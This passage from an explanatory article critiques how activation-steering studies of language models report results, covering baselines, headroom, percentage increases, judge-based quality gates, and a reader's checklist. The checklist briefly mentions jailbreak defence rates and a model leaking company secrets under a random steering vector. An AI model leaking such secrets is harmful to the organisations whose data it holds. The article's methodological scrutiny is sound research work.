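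The study also keeps the set of questions fixed. An alternative measure divides the number of answers that follow the passage by the number that clearly follow either the passage or memory, but steering can change this total. Suppose an unsteered model follows the passage 70 times in 100, uses memory 20 times and gives 10 unclear answers, and steering changes these counts to 45, 15 and 40. The alternative measure falls only from 78% to 75%, although the model follows the passage 25 fewer times. In one of Gupta and Gupta's tests, correcting the error caused by the changing total moved the estimated effect from −0.040 to −0.162.

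Their rates are still imperfect because they depend on whether the answer's words appear in the text, and steered models often mentioned an answer without committing to it. In a blind check of 100 outputs, one of the researchers agreed more often with a language-model judge than with the word matching. The check deliberately included many disputed cases, so it shows where word matching fails but not how often.

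The printed rates also let readers check claims about headroom. In another test, Gupta and Gupta removed one direction from the activations, which raised the rate from 46.7% to 50.4%. Adding a different direction then raised it to 54.7%, but this change was not significant. They suggest that the first step had left little room for improvement. However, almost half the scale remained above 50.4%, and DPO had reached 75.9%, so any limit lay in what steering could achieve in this model rather than in the scale.

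### Percentage increases near a floor

Xenos and colleagues also report their unsteered scores, but they summarise some comparisons as percentage increases because their three models start from different scores. The same gain in points is a larger percentage increase when the baseline is low. The table shows their own method's results on three benchmarks with Gemma 2 9B. AxBench tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, while the other two test emotions and personality traits. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

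| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | Percentage increase | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | +394% | 37% |
| Emotion (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 89.4 | +285% | 86% |
| Personality (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 82.4 | +36% | 55% |

AxBench has the largest percentage increase, although steering used the smallest share of its headroom. The personality score could have risen by at most 65%, even with a perfect result, while the AxBench score could have risen by more than 1,000%. A small error in a low baseline can also change the percentage a lot. If the unsteered AxBench score had been 0.14 instead of 0.17, the same steered score would have been a 500% increase.

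AxBench's scoring method helps create its floor. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, so it is zero if any rating is zero. A perfectly fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0. An unsteered model is unlikely to mention a concept it wasn't asked about, so its score starts near zero however good its answers are.

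### Quality gates

On the emotion and personality benchmarks, Xenos and colleagues exclude steering strengths that damage the text. They accept a strength only if the judge's ratings for fluency and for keeping to the task both exceed 85 out of 100, and then report the strongest effect among the accepted strengths.

They also repeated the analysis with other gates. On the emotion benchmark, raising the gate from 75 to 90 reduced the average increase for their method from 340% to 276%, and for the best of the older methods from 292% to 201%. The weakest method stayed at 6% throughout because it hardly changed the text. A strict gate therefore narrows the gap between strong and weak methods.

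No method would pass a gate at 95 or 100, because a score has to exceed the gate and the highest average quality any method reached was exactly 95. This may be a ceiling effect in the judge's ratings. The judge's instructions include a sample of natural, fluent prose with a fluency score of 95, and the judge gave the same score to the unsteered answers that the paper prints from both benchmarks. Those answers would also fail a gate at 95, so failing it doesn't show that steering damaged the text.

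Human raters gave 77% of answers the top mark for fluency on AxBench's three-point scale, while the language-model judge gave most of the same answers the middle mark. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.19. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to the ceiling in the human ratings, which left little variation to correlate.

Strict gates can also change which behaviours the average covers. On the personality benchmark, one method's average increase rose from 24% to 25% when the gate went from 85 to 90. For a fixed set of traits and settings, a stricter gate can only remove options, so a rise suggests that the set has changed. No strength of that method passed the stricter gate for one of the five traits in Gemma, so the average covered only the other four. On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues avoided unequal comparisons by keeping only the concepts that passed for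 every method and model. That left 50 concepts at a gate of 1.2 out of 2, 11 at 1.6 and none at 1.7.

Even a demanding gate can miss broken answers if it applies to the average score. If 90% of answers score 95 for fluency and the other 10% are gibberish scoring 0, the average is 85.5, which passes a gate of 85. The share of broken answers shows the damage more clearly.

### What a reader needs to judge a steering claim

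A short list of facts would expose the main errors in the cases above:

- The unsteered and steered scores, with the number of answers behind each. Without them, the 394% increase on AxBench looks like the best result of the three benchmarks.
- How the baseline varies between prompts. The evaluation marker's average of 63.2% on BIG-Bench Hard concealed prompts near 0% and 100%.
- Separate results for adding and subtracting the vector. A vector that only lowers a trait can have the same steerability slope as one that works in both directions.
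- All the doses tested, their size relative to the activations, and the rule for choosing among them. Tested only at a dose of 43, the vector in Pinto's OLMo 2 agent would have seemed useless.
- The number of broken or undecided answers, as a share of a fixed total. Repetitive text gave Gemma 2 9B a perfect defence rate against jailbreaks.
- The effect of random vectors on the same prompts, at a dose that disturbs the model as much as the real vector does. A single random vector changed how often Qwen3.6 27B leaked company secrets by 46 points.
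- Side-effect tests with room to get worse, and an interval for each change. A GPQA score close to guessing can hardly fall, whatever the model has lost.
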